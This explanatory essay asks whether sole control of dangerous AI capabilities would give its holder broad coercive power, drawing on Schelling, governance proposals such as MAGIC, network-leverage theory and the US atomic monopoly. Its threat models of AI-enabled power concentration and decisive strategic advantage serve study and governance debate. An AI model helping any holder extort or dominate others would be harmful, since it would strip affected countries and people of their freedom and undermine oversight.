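# Whether exclusive control of the most dangerous AI capabilities confers broad coercive power

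## What does it mean to hold a dangerous AI capability alone under a narrow charter?

A holder has exclusive control of an AI capability when it can run that capability and no one else has it or a near equivalent. The holder may be a company, a state or an international body. Several writers on AI governance have proposed deliberately giving one holder exclusive control of the most dangerous AI capabilities, under a narrow charter that limits it to a listed set of capabilities and purposes. Most of the proposals date from 2023 or later, though some borrow from 1946 plans for the international control of atomic energy. Their appeal is that accidents and misuse should be rarer if fewer actors have these capabilities. The dispute is over whether the holder could still use its position to coerce others on unrelated matters, with or without a charter. For example, a body that alone could shut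 down other countries' power grids might be able to make demands that have nothing to do with power grids.

The argument for concentrating dangerous capabilities follows Thomas Hobbes, who reasoned in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who can all kill one another, with no common power over them, live in permanent danger and do better to hand the means of violence to one sovereign. Suppose that a hundred laboratories, governments and lone fanatics can each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, by malice or by accident, independently of the others. The chance that the year passes without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the hundredth power, about 37%. With one holder it is 99%. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, worry most about "destruction-dominant" technologies, which can destroy on a large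 scale and against which no defence exists. If AI uncovers any, a single sociopath could do enough damage to make some control of them a matter of life and death. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), expect cybercriminals and hostile states to use advanced AI widely, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. John Locke objected to Hobbes's kind of reasoning on the grounds that people who fear polecats and foxes should not look for safety with a lion. The calculation above omits how much more a sole holder could do with its position than any one of a hundred rivals.

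### The three capabilities

A cyber attack involves finding flaws in software and using them to break into, rob or disable the computers that run it. AI models have become good at finding these flaws. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same list can help a defender patch the flaws or an attacker exploit them. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, has warned that the best models could surpass current security expertise within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*.

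Weapons design here means helping to devise weapons, especially chemical and biological ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company whose researchers used AI tools to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within a few hours. Some were known poisons, such as the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be orders of magnitude more toxic. To turn one of these molecules into a weapon, someone would still have to make it, keep it stable and deliver it.

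AI that improves AI does the research and engineering that produces the next AI system. It injures nobody directly, but it matters because a holder whose models help build their successors faster might pull ahead of every rival and gain the other two capabilities along the way. How far AI has progressed at this work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He also argues that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied.

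### Designs for a confined monopoly

The most tightly confined design comes from Tom Davidson, who writes on AI and the concentration of power. His "Pre-Training Project" would be the only body in the West allowed to increase the computing power used in pre-training, the long and costly first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Beyond that, the project would only assess the model for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those two jobs require. More than five companies would then adapt the model to particular uses, build products around it, sell access and check the safety of each use. The project would thus have no Western competitor to race against, but it could not charge monopoly prices, steer the technology to its own benefit or spend its profits on lobbying. Davidson grants that the idea needs more work, in particular on whether such limits would hold.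 The project's work would include making AI agents for AI research, which matters a good deal for the argument over leverage because the project would have AI that improves AI from the start.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a larger arrangement, an "International Monopoly", in which one international body would centralize the knowledge or physical resources essential for building transformative AI, meaning AI that changes some part of economic or social life rapidly and irreversibly. They model it on the American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which concluded that inspection alone could not give security against atomic weapons and proposed international control of uranium and thorium from the mine onward. For AI, the closest equivalent to uranium is the supply of advanced chips. The body might also keep its training methods secret. Much else, including code and data analysis, could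 stay dispersed, so long as no one could produce transformative AI without the monopoly's involvement. The advantage over a treaty that only caps development is that inspectors would not have to examine what each state was training.

They also suggest two ways for the major powers to keep some control over such a body. Training runs might require cryptographic keys from several governments, much as launching a nuclear weapon often takes two people. Or the body might keep its computers where any major power could credibly threaten them with a conventional strike, a crude but perhaps workable way to shut it down. They think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than a non-proliferation regime or verified limits on development.

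The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have the broadest remit. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, highly secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a limit on computing power, and would lower that limit as algorithms became more efficient. The paper suggests an initial limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations. Cloud-computing firms would enforce the ban, backed by export controls on chips. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and move to stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. Members would share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from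 the same month, also gives MAGIC an exclusive mandate for frontier research under a global cap on computing power.

MAGIC's charter is narrow in that it leaves specialised AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, in everyone's hands and binds the consortium to careful procedure. But it does not limit the consortium to a short list of dangerous capabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that, if all goes well, MAGIC will build general-purpose systems able to automate a large fraction of the economic tasks people now do. A consortium with such systems could withhold far more than one that held only cyber weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would agree to the scheme.

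A single state could also hold the capability. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make such a project safer. The proposals are mostly procedural: a board to which Congress gives legal power to approve or refuse new training runs, formal thresholds for stopping, and emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse also says the project's leaders should plan how to exploit a decisive advantage over adversaries without using violence, provoking retaliation or ending the adversaries' sovereignty, but concedes that this may be impossible. A government with such a plan would be building the capability partly to use it, not just to safeguard it.

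### Four senses of "control"

Writers on these designs say "control" for at least four things:

1. Possession of the weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are a file, which someone can copy, steal or lock away.
2. The ability to run the model. This takes computing power and any keys or passwords that protect the system. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that housing an AI system takes far more modest equipment than creating one, so whoever possesses the weights can usually run them unless somebody has gone to the trouble of preventing it.
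3. The authority to use the model on a target, or right of use. A testing team may run a cyber model against its own practice network every day and have no authority at all to aim it at a foreign railway.
4. The power to decide who else gets access.

"Custody" means possession, whether or not the holder has the ability or authority to use what it holds. An institution that stores a sealed, encrypted copy of a model possesses the weights but cannot use them, while a customer can run a model over the internet without possessing it. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its general release, Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass its checks. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.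 In both cases the company keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.

The proposals differ in which of the four each holder would have. MAGIC would possess the weights, run the models and govern access to what it made. The International Monopoly with keys in several capitals would own the machines but could not start a training run by itself. Davidson's project would give up selling access, but how much control over access it kept would depend on who chooses the companies that do sell it and whether they receive copies of the weights or only a connection to the project's computers. If the project could drop a company from the list or switch off its connection, it would still control access. Unlike the rest, a rule about right of use changes only what the holder is allowed to do and leaves its abilities unchanged.

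### Coercion, narrow and broad

Coercion is getting someone to act against their own preference by threatening harm or the loss of something they need. It differs from plain force, which doesn't require the victim's cooperation, and from trade, which leaves a party who refuses no worse off than before. Refusing to sell can be hard to classify. If the holder of a model charges a high price to a hospital system that has never used it, that is trade. But if the hospitals have come to depend on the model to protect their records, threatening to cut them off unless the health ministry changes its policy is coercion under this definition, even though the holder attacks nobody. Threats meant to make a target do something are called compellence, and threats meant to stop it from doing something are called deterrence.

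A charter is meant to give its holder some power over others. Within its subject, a body responsible for dangerous cyber capabilities might require a software company to patch a flaw within thirty days, or a laboratory to admit inspectors, and withdraw access if they refuse. Broad coercive power is the ability to extract concessions on many matters unrelated to the capability, such as a tariff, a military base, a vote at the United Nations, or the dismissal of a minister. The two kinds of power become harder to distinguish as the charter's subject widens. Emery-Xu and colleagues call nuclear weapons a deep but narrow technology, one that transformed warfare and little else, and think advanced AI will probably be both deep and broad. A charter that covers "advanced AI" may therefore let its holder intervene in most of an economy without breaking the charter's terms.

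The critics claim that sole possession of a dangerous capability brings broad power whatever the charter says, because someone who can ruin you can make demands about anything. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging all Western AGI projects would remove the rivals with the expertise and motive to expose abuses, leave the rest of the world with worse access to advanced AI, and tie the remaining project more closely to the US government. Checks written into that project's design would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to go back on. Forethought's best guess, held with much uncertainty, is that centralising would do more harm than good. Emery-Xu and colleagues are friendlier to a monopoly but share part of the fear, since the body holding it might usurp power itself, or a group of states might capture it and shut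 the others out.

Defenders argue that a holder with custody of a capability but no right to use it has little leverage, especially over matters outside its charter, provided that custody and use are really separate and that others keep their own protection. An international scientific agency that looked after nuclear material would lack the means to deliver a warhead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI monopoly might similarly lack the physical forces to become a global hegemon. Davidson's ban on selling and lobbying is meant to close off the commercial and political routes to leverage. Defenders would add distributed defences held by many independent actors, such as patched software, disease surveillance and armed forces able to retaliate. They would also prefer foreclosure guarantees to promises. These guarantees are steps taken now to make later misuse impossible or very hard,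 not merely unlawful.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Nobody holds a monopoly on the most dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on the research institute Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, with Google close behind, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Which developer leads also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but puts it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index that month, and on 26 November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model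 score. The leading American developers are at most months apart, and their order changes within weeks. Chinese developers, many of whose models are open-weight (anyone may download the weights), trail by three to six months and perhaps as many as nine, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

These comparisons cover released models and general ability, so they cannot rule out a lead in one dangerous skill or in an unreleased model. A developer can also be alone in holding a particular discovery for a while. Late in November, Anthropic published theoretical findings against lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting sensitive data, after first showing them to outside cryptographers and the US government, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Before sharing them, it presumably had the findings to itself. Anthropic said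 they had no practical consequences for present-day security systems, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies warned of discoveries that do affect some cryptography now in use, but they attributed these to more than one company. A laboratory that did find a serious break might not keep it to itself for long, because the method could be stolen, as CBS News pointed out in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

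## How would holding one capability give power over unrelated matters?

Even if only one developer or state had a dangerous capability, having it would not by itself make others comply with its demands. Suppose the holder alone can shut down foreign power grids and wants a mid-sized country to drop a tariff. The threat will work only if several conditions are met. The holder must be able to do the country serious harm or take away something it needs. The country must have no substitute for what it would lose and no counter-threat strong enough to deter the holder. Its government must believe that the harm will come if it refuses and will not come if it complies. Finally, the holder must tie the threat to the tariff, which has nothing to do with electricity. Critics who claim that someone who can ruin you can make demands about anything are inferring the last condition from the first and skipping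 the ones in between.

### Threats and assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something against resistance and works on weeds and floods as well as armies, whereas the power to hurt works only on someone who has something to lose. Inflicting pain gains nothing directly, so the power to hurt is mainly useful for making people change their behaviour to avoid being hurt. It succeeds best when the threatener never has to carry out the threat. The threat of violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, though Denmark came through almost unharmed by European standards.

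The power to hurt is also more versatile than brute force. Schelling remarks that by force alone we cannot even lead a horse to water; we have to drag it, and we cannot make it drink. An army can seize a port by force, but a threat of pain can induce anything the victim is able to do, such as signing a treaty, handing over a fugitive or changing a vote. Similarly, a capability to disable a country's power grid can do more than turn off the lights, because the threat of using it can extract any concession the country's government is able to make. This argument is the best theoretical support the critics have, and it is not specific to AI.

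But the threat works only if the holder knows what the target values, and the target knows which behaviour will bring the harm and which will avert it. Conceding must also be less painful for the target than the threatened harm. The target's ability to retaliate affects the holder's willingness to begin, but it does not keep the target's own grid running, because pain on one side does not cancel pain on the other the way opposing strengths can.

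Demands on unrelated matters are usually compellent, because the holder wants the target to do something new. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gives several reasons why such demands are harder to press than deterrent ones. A deterrer can set up the threat and wait, while a compeller generally has to start something, set a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the other side acts. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works nobody ever carries it out. Threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves works much less well, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb has gone off, and by then the damage is done. The most catastrophic capabilities are thus poorly suited to small demands. A holder that wanted a tariff cut could hardly threaten a pandemic over it, and would do better with a harm it could inflict in small doses and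 then stop.

Compliance with a compellent threat is also easy to see. A country that repeals a tariff the week after a blackout has visibly submitted, whereas one that refrains from an invasion can say that it never meant to invade. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, but could not accept evacuating it under duress. Humiliation gives a country another reason to refuse a demand, although a holder can reduce the humiliation by making its demands privately and leaving them a little vague.

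A coercive threat also needs an assurance that complying will end it. "One more step and I shoot" is a useful threat only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. In deterrence, every day that he stays put and nobody shoots helps confirm the assurance. The victim of a compellent threat has to give something up first and then hope that no second demand follows. Schelling thinks the difficulty grows when threat and demand have no natural connection. Suppose the Soviet Union wants Pan American Airways to stop flying through the air corridor to Berlin. If it harasses planes in the corridor, the airline can see what the dispute is about and what would end it. If it harasses the airline's polar flights and announces that this is punishment for Berlin, the airline has less reason to think that the harassment will stop when the Berlin flights do, or that the Soviets won't make other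 demands in the meantime.

If a cyber custodian withdraws a company's access until the company patches a flaw, the company can tell from the sanction what would satisfy the custodian, as with the planes in the corridor. If the same custodian turned off a country's electricity until the country lowered a tariff, the government would have to ask why the demands should stop at the tariff. Defenders of a confined monopoly can fairly claim that this makes broad coercion harder. How much harder depends on how much harm the holder can threaten.

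### A simple model of concession

A little arithmetic makes the conditions easier to compare. Let *H* be the harm the holder can do, *p* the chance the target sees of suffering it after a refusal, and *r* the chance it sees of suffering it even after complying. Let *C* be the cost of the concession. A target that refuses expects to lose *p* × *H*. A target that complies loses *C* for certain and still expects to lose *r* × *H*. Complying is the cheaper course when *C* + *rH* is less than *pH*, which is to say when

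*C* < (*p* − *r*) × *H*.

The right-hand side is the most the holder can extract. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates, and the unit could be a billion dollars or anything else that can measure both sides.

| Case | H | p | r | Most the holder can extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charter | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Charter | 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Charter and distributed defences | 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
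| Charter, catastrophic harm | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 300 |

If the harm is 100 and there is no charter, a refusal raises the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points, so the target will give up anything worth less than 25 to avoid that. A charter that people mostly trust lowers this limit to 3. If defences then prevent four-fifths of the damage, the limit falls to 0.6 and the holder can hope for little more than small concessions, so the defenders' case looks very strong so far.

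The last row shows that a small doubt about a charter matters greatly when the harm is catastrophic. The charter is exactly as trustworthy as before and again removes 88% of the holder's leverage, but that only reduces it from 2,500 to 300, which is twelve times what the holder of the smaller capability could extract with no charter at all. Defences that stopped four-fifths of the harm would still leave 60. Reducing the leverage to 3 through the charter alone would require shrinking the gap between *p* and *r* from three in a hundred to three in ten thousand, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that an institution never tested in a crisis was that reliable.

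The formula does not depend on what the demand is about. *C* can be the cost of conceding a tariff, a military base, a vote or all three. The holder's leverage therefore works like a budget. With a budget of 25, the holder can get a tariff cut that costs the target 10 and a base that costs it 12, but not the dismissal of a minister at 5 as well. Broad coercive power is then a budget large enough to cover many matters that the target cares about. The problem of the unconnected demand appears as a rise in *r*. If the target of the uncharted holder doubts that it will be left alone afterwards, and *r* rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the budget falls from 25 to 15. That is a substantial cut, but a holder who can threaten 10,000 could absorb it easily.

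It also follows that leverage depends on the gap between *p* and *r*, not on how dangerous the holder is. A madman who will strike with a probability of 30% whatever anyone does is terrifying but can extract nothing. A charter reduces coercive power only so far as it lowers the chance of harm to those who refuse, and some reforms that sound reassuring would increase the holder's leverage. Suppose that *p* is 0.30 and *r* is 0.25, so that complying reduces the risk very little and the budget is 5. If a new rule protects everyone in good standing with the holder, and *r* drops to 0.05 while *p* stays the same, the budget rises to 25.

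Some recent work addresses how high *r* would be for a dominant holder. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it alone acquired AI that outperformed people at most or all cognitive tasks. Other governments might fear that it would use a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals, and to keep doing so) to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to reassurance. The first is that a country's current behavior, and what it currently stands to lose, may be poor evidence of how it will act once it is far more powerful and less constrained. Even a very large financial penalty, for example, might look trivial after an AI-driven boom. The second is that intentions change, because new people take office and existing leaders may come to want dominance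 as it comes within reach. Both obstacles raise *r*. A government that expects to be destroyed whether or not it complies has no reason to comply, so distrust limits what the holder can extort. However, distrust may also give that government a reason to attack first.

### What the model omits

The target in the model can only concede or refuse, but a real state can also sabotage the holder, build its own capability, find allies or go to war. Patell and Guest suggest that an adversary might accept even a risk of nuclear escalation to prevent a decisive advantage if the threat looked severe enough, although they note that writers on the subject disagree widely about how likely this is. They are also unsure that such an advantage is technically possible, since the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable level. An adversary that shared these doubts, or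 expected to catch up in a few years, would be easier to reassure.

The model also leaves out the harm to the holder. It takes *p* as given, but *p* depends on whether carrying out the threat would leave the holder worse off. *Credible Commitments*, a text on the strategic use of threats and promises, points out that a threat hurts its maker when it fails to influence the other side. The holder must then either do the damage and accept whatever retaliation, resignations and lawsuits follow, or back down in public. This objection is limited, because *Credible Commitments* also rejects the common belief that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. A holder can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would be harmful to itself by restricting its own freedom to back out, for example with a system that automatically cuts off access on a certain date and that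 no one can stop.

A holder also chooses how much to demand, and it may demand more the more powerful it is. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a formal model to show that greater military power emboldens coercers to make riskier demands, so their threats fail more often. When they believe the target is resolute, they moderate their demands and succeed more often. If a monopolist often failed to extract concessions, it might therefore have demanded too much rather than been weak. Its failed threats would still harm the countries that had refused.

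Overreach could sometimes proceed by small steps. Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The overseers of a charter could be in the same position as the parents. A cyber custodian might begin by requiring its customers to patch known flaws, then require audits, then vet their software suppliers, and finally decide which countries' suppliers may bid. Though every requirement has some connection to security, the custodian would by then be setting trade policy.

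Treating a country as one calculating person is a further simplification. The person who decides for a government may not be the one who suffers, and people who would gladly give in may lack the authority to do so. In Schelling's example, Hitler could not be coerced; some of his generals could, but their plot against him failed. A blackout that makes millions of voters miserable influences a minister only through the party, parliament and street protests. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 100. Governments that behave like buyers of insurance would concede more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, and those that dismiss remote dangers would concede less.

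Finally, *p* is a belief about everyone who might direct the capability, including people the charter does not mention. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Even if a company followed its charter exactly, foreign ministers could still be convinced that the US government would override it in an emergency.

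### Leverage by withholding

A holder can coerce others without attacking them, by withholding something they depend on. Schelling observes that landlords have found that turning off the water and electricity gets rid of a tenant about as well as strong-arm methods do, more slowly but with less risk of a fight. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy, including the Aosta Valley, and declared that they would treat any attempt by their allies to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman got them to withdraw without using force, by telling de Gaulle that the French army, which depended completely on American supplies, would get no more until it left.

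In the model, *H* is now the value of what the target would lose minus the value of its best alternative. If a country's hospitals get a benefit worth 100 from a model that guards their records, and a rival model would give them 80, the holder of the better model can threaten a loss of only 20. If no rival exists, the holder can threaten the full 100. Withholding access also eases the problem of assurance. The target has some reason to believe that compliance will end the matter, because restoring access is quick and visible, and a holder that charges for the service profits by restoring it. A cut-off therefore works better than an attack for demands on unrelated subjects.

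The best-known theory of this kind of leverage concerns the networks that carry money, goods and information. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) begins with how these networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to the points that already have the most connections. A service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, and the central players learn more than the rest. Eventually, without anyone planning it, most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, which individual firms cannot easily leave unless everybody else does too. Even the internet, which was designed to route around any blockage, sends 97% of its intercontinental traffic through about 300 cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

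A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Whoever controls a hub can interrupt dealings between third parties, which distinguishes this advantage from that of a state that can open or close a large market to outsiders, or of a supplier with one dependent customer.

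A central position in a network is not enough, however. In banking, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and cut them off, because they had jurisdiction over the main hub, the payment-messaging network SWIFT, and had the laws and agencies to use it. On the internet, the United States was at least as central, and after the attacks of September 2001 it collected intelligence on a vast scale from American technology and telecommunications companies. But it did not cut other countries off, because it had no institutions that could make American internet companies exclude foreigners, and several administrations thought an open network served the country better.

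The contrast gives some support to defenders of confined monopolies, who can reply that a custodian without a right of use resembles the United States on the internet, which is well placed to exclude others but lacks the means. Yet most of the proposed designs would give the holder those means. A body chartered to keep dangerous capabilities from the wrong people needs to vet users, keep a register of those it approves and be able to remove them. It could use the procedures meant for refusing terrorists to refuse a health ministry. It would probably also gather information useful for coercion. If customers run the model on the holder's computers and the holder checks their requests for misuse, it will learn which systems each country's defenders are worried about, and Schelling noted that a coercer needs to know what its target treasures and fears.

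Farrell and Newman acknowledge limits to their theory. No single point controls the oil market, for instance, because it is liquid and has many sellers. Countries that are less connected to global networks are also less exposed. Targets can adapt, as Germany did before the First World War, when Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade depended on. Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". The greatest danger to a state that controls a hub may come from its own allies, who are the most likely to control other hubs or be able to build replacements. They will tolerate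 the arrangement as long as leaving would be worse for them than staying.

On this theory, the leverage gained by withholding something tends to weaken with use. An AI monopoly might be an exception, because some of the proposals would outlaw the development of alternatives. MAGIC, for example, would ban large training runs elsewhere, so a country that had been cut off once could not lawfully train a comparable replacement. Even without a monopoly, access to the best models is precarious. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, as the United States showed in June 2026.

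### Power without a threat

A holder might go decades without threatening or refusing anyone. Whether its position would still be objectionable depends on what freedom is, which is disputed.

One side calls itself republican, after the Roman republic. It holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. Republicans call this domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a slaveholder who lets the people he has enslaved go about their business, but only for as long as he likes. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Roman thought, in which a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed, and says that in contemporary versions any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom.

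On this view, a sole holder that could ruin any country and answered to nobody would dominate all of them from its first day. Its good character would not protect them, since they would all depend on its staying good, but outside control might. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that republicans count a power to interfere as domination only when it is arbitrary, meaning that whoever has it can use it at will and with impunity because no institution forces him to respect the interests of those he affects. A charter might therefore prevent domination if independent courts could enforce it against the holder, but it would not if the holder could rewrite it or break it without consequences.

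Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that how free a person is at a given time depends partly on the probability that she will suffer interference later, an account set out in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*. This does not commit them to calling the lucky slave free. If the master leaves her alone only because she flatters him and avoids everything he dislikes, she is unable to perform many combinations of actions. For example, she cannot both speak her mind and have a quiet evening. The relevant probability is the chance of interference if she tries to do the thing in question, which may be high if she defies her master.

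That conditional probability is very close to the model of concession's *p*, the chance of harm after a refusal. So Carter and Kramer would not infer from a quiet decade that a monopoly was harmless. If a government had dropped its tariff before anyone asked, for fear of what the holder might do, it would have lost some freedom on both their account and Pettit's. The two accounts differ only when the holder would be very unlikely to interfere whatever anyone did. Republicans still find unfreedom in that case, while Carter and Kramer see a good deal of freedom and doubt that the case is realistic.

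Carter and Shnayderman add that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free, because some group might always manage to seize the state and do as it pleased. The philosopher Gerald Gaus had earlier imagined a former Soviet general who secretly keeps a nuclear missile he can launch at any time. The general makes everyone less secure, but it seems odd to say that he makes everyone on earth less free. This is a fair point against the republicans, but every foreign ministry would know about MAGIC and might adjust its policies to please it, which nobody would do for a general whose missile is secret.

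Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers whether domination can occur without probable interference, or the reverse. The two accounts might yield the same judgements because they describe one phenomenon, or because they describe two that usually occur together. If they describe two, their judgements could differ in an unusual case, and a heavily guarded AI monopoly might be one. Suppose a dangerous model is kept in encrypted storage, four governments hold keys that must be used together, and a joint decision to misuse it is extremely unlikely. Carter and Kramer could regard this as nearly unobjectionable. Pettit's argument instead raises the question of whether anyone could stop or punish the four governments if they did agree. If no one could, every other country is at their mercy, however unlikely misuse is. Suppose instead that the holder is subject to strict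 and effective law, but its security is so poor that a rogue employee has a 2% chance each year of getting at the model and using it. No one can misuse the capability with impunity, so the republican objection is weak, but on the probability view this arrangement is much worse than the first.

In practice the two sides would often give the same advice. A catastrophe removes nearly every option its victims would have had, so even a small probability of one counts heavily in Carter and Kramer's measure. Kramer, a critic of the republicans, concludes in a passage quoted by Carter and Shnayderman that anyone who wants to minimise the exercise of oppressive powers should typically "minimize the accumulation of such powers in the first place". This is an argument against creating a monopoly, and it relies only on probability.

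An unused monopoly may also be wrong in a way that neither account of freedom captures. Pettit discusses a challenge from Niko Kolodny, who is sympathetic to the republicans but thinks the evil they describe is really subordination, the standing of an inferior to a superior. Both are writing about citizens and the state, and applying the idea to countries, which are not persons and have never been equal in power, is a further step. If that step is sound, governments could be quite confident that the holder would never use the capability against them and still object to ranking beneath it.

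## How much did the United States gain from its atomic monopoly?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one of its own. No other episode comes so close to sole possession of a decisive weapon. No charter restricted what the president could do with the bomb, and he had already used it twice. Yet the Soviet Union conceded on few issues in those four years, and historians still dispute whether the bomb had much to do with those concessions. If sole possession of such a weapon were enough for broad coercive power, the Soviet Union should have conceded on many.

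### A monopoly with very few bombs

In a 1982 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the historian David Rosenberg put the US stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Later official figures give about 170 for 1949, and some independent estimates are higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* puts the peak at 31,255, in 1967.

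Even the early totals overstate the arsenal, because they count sets of parts rather than assembled bombs. In April 1947 the country probably had parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few they had. For a time, technical problems seemed likely to partly shut down the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium. Someone present when President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

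The bombs were also hard to deliver. The standard bomb was heavy and awkwardly shaped, and Rosenberg reports that 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. A B-29 bomber needed special modification to carry it, and through 1948 the air force had only about 30 modified aircraft. Meanwhile, the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, and American planners expected it to overrun much of the continent if war came.

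A shortage of weapons limits coercion only if the target knows about it. The US government kept the number of bombs secret even from most of its own officials. But Soviet spies, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, had worked inside the wartime bomb project, so Stalin may have known roughly how slowly the Americans could make bombs.

### London, Iran and Berlin

American leaders disagreed from the start about what the bomb could gain them. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, believed that nobody could keep the science behind it secret forever, and that making a show of having the bomb during negotiations would drive the Soviets to build their own. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets understood only power.

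Secretary of State James Byrnes had a chance to use the atomic monopoly as leverage in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London five weeks after Hiroshima. He wanted the Soviet Union to accept more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which its army occupied, before the United States would sign peace treaties with them. At a reception, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes never made a threat, Molotov conceded nothing, and the meeting ended without agreement. In December the two sides agreed in Moscow to token additions to both governments, which left communists in charge. Truman's success in getting French troops to leave Italy's Aosta Valley in June 1945 suggests that he had more leverage over an ally that needed American deliveries than over a rival that faced an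 American atomic monopoly.

The Iranian crisis of 1946 looks more like a success. Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war, and a treaty obliged them to leave by 2 March 1946. They stayed, and Moscow backed a separatist government in Iranian Azerbaijan. The United States protested and supported Iran's complaint to the United Nations Security Council. In late March the Soviets announced that they would withdraw, and they had done so by May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no such document. The Iranian prime minister had also given Stalin another reason to leave by offering him an oil concession, which Iran's parliament rejected the following year. The bomb may have influenced Stalin, but the events can be explained without it.

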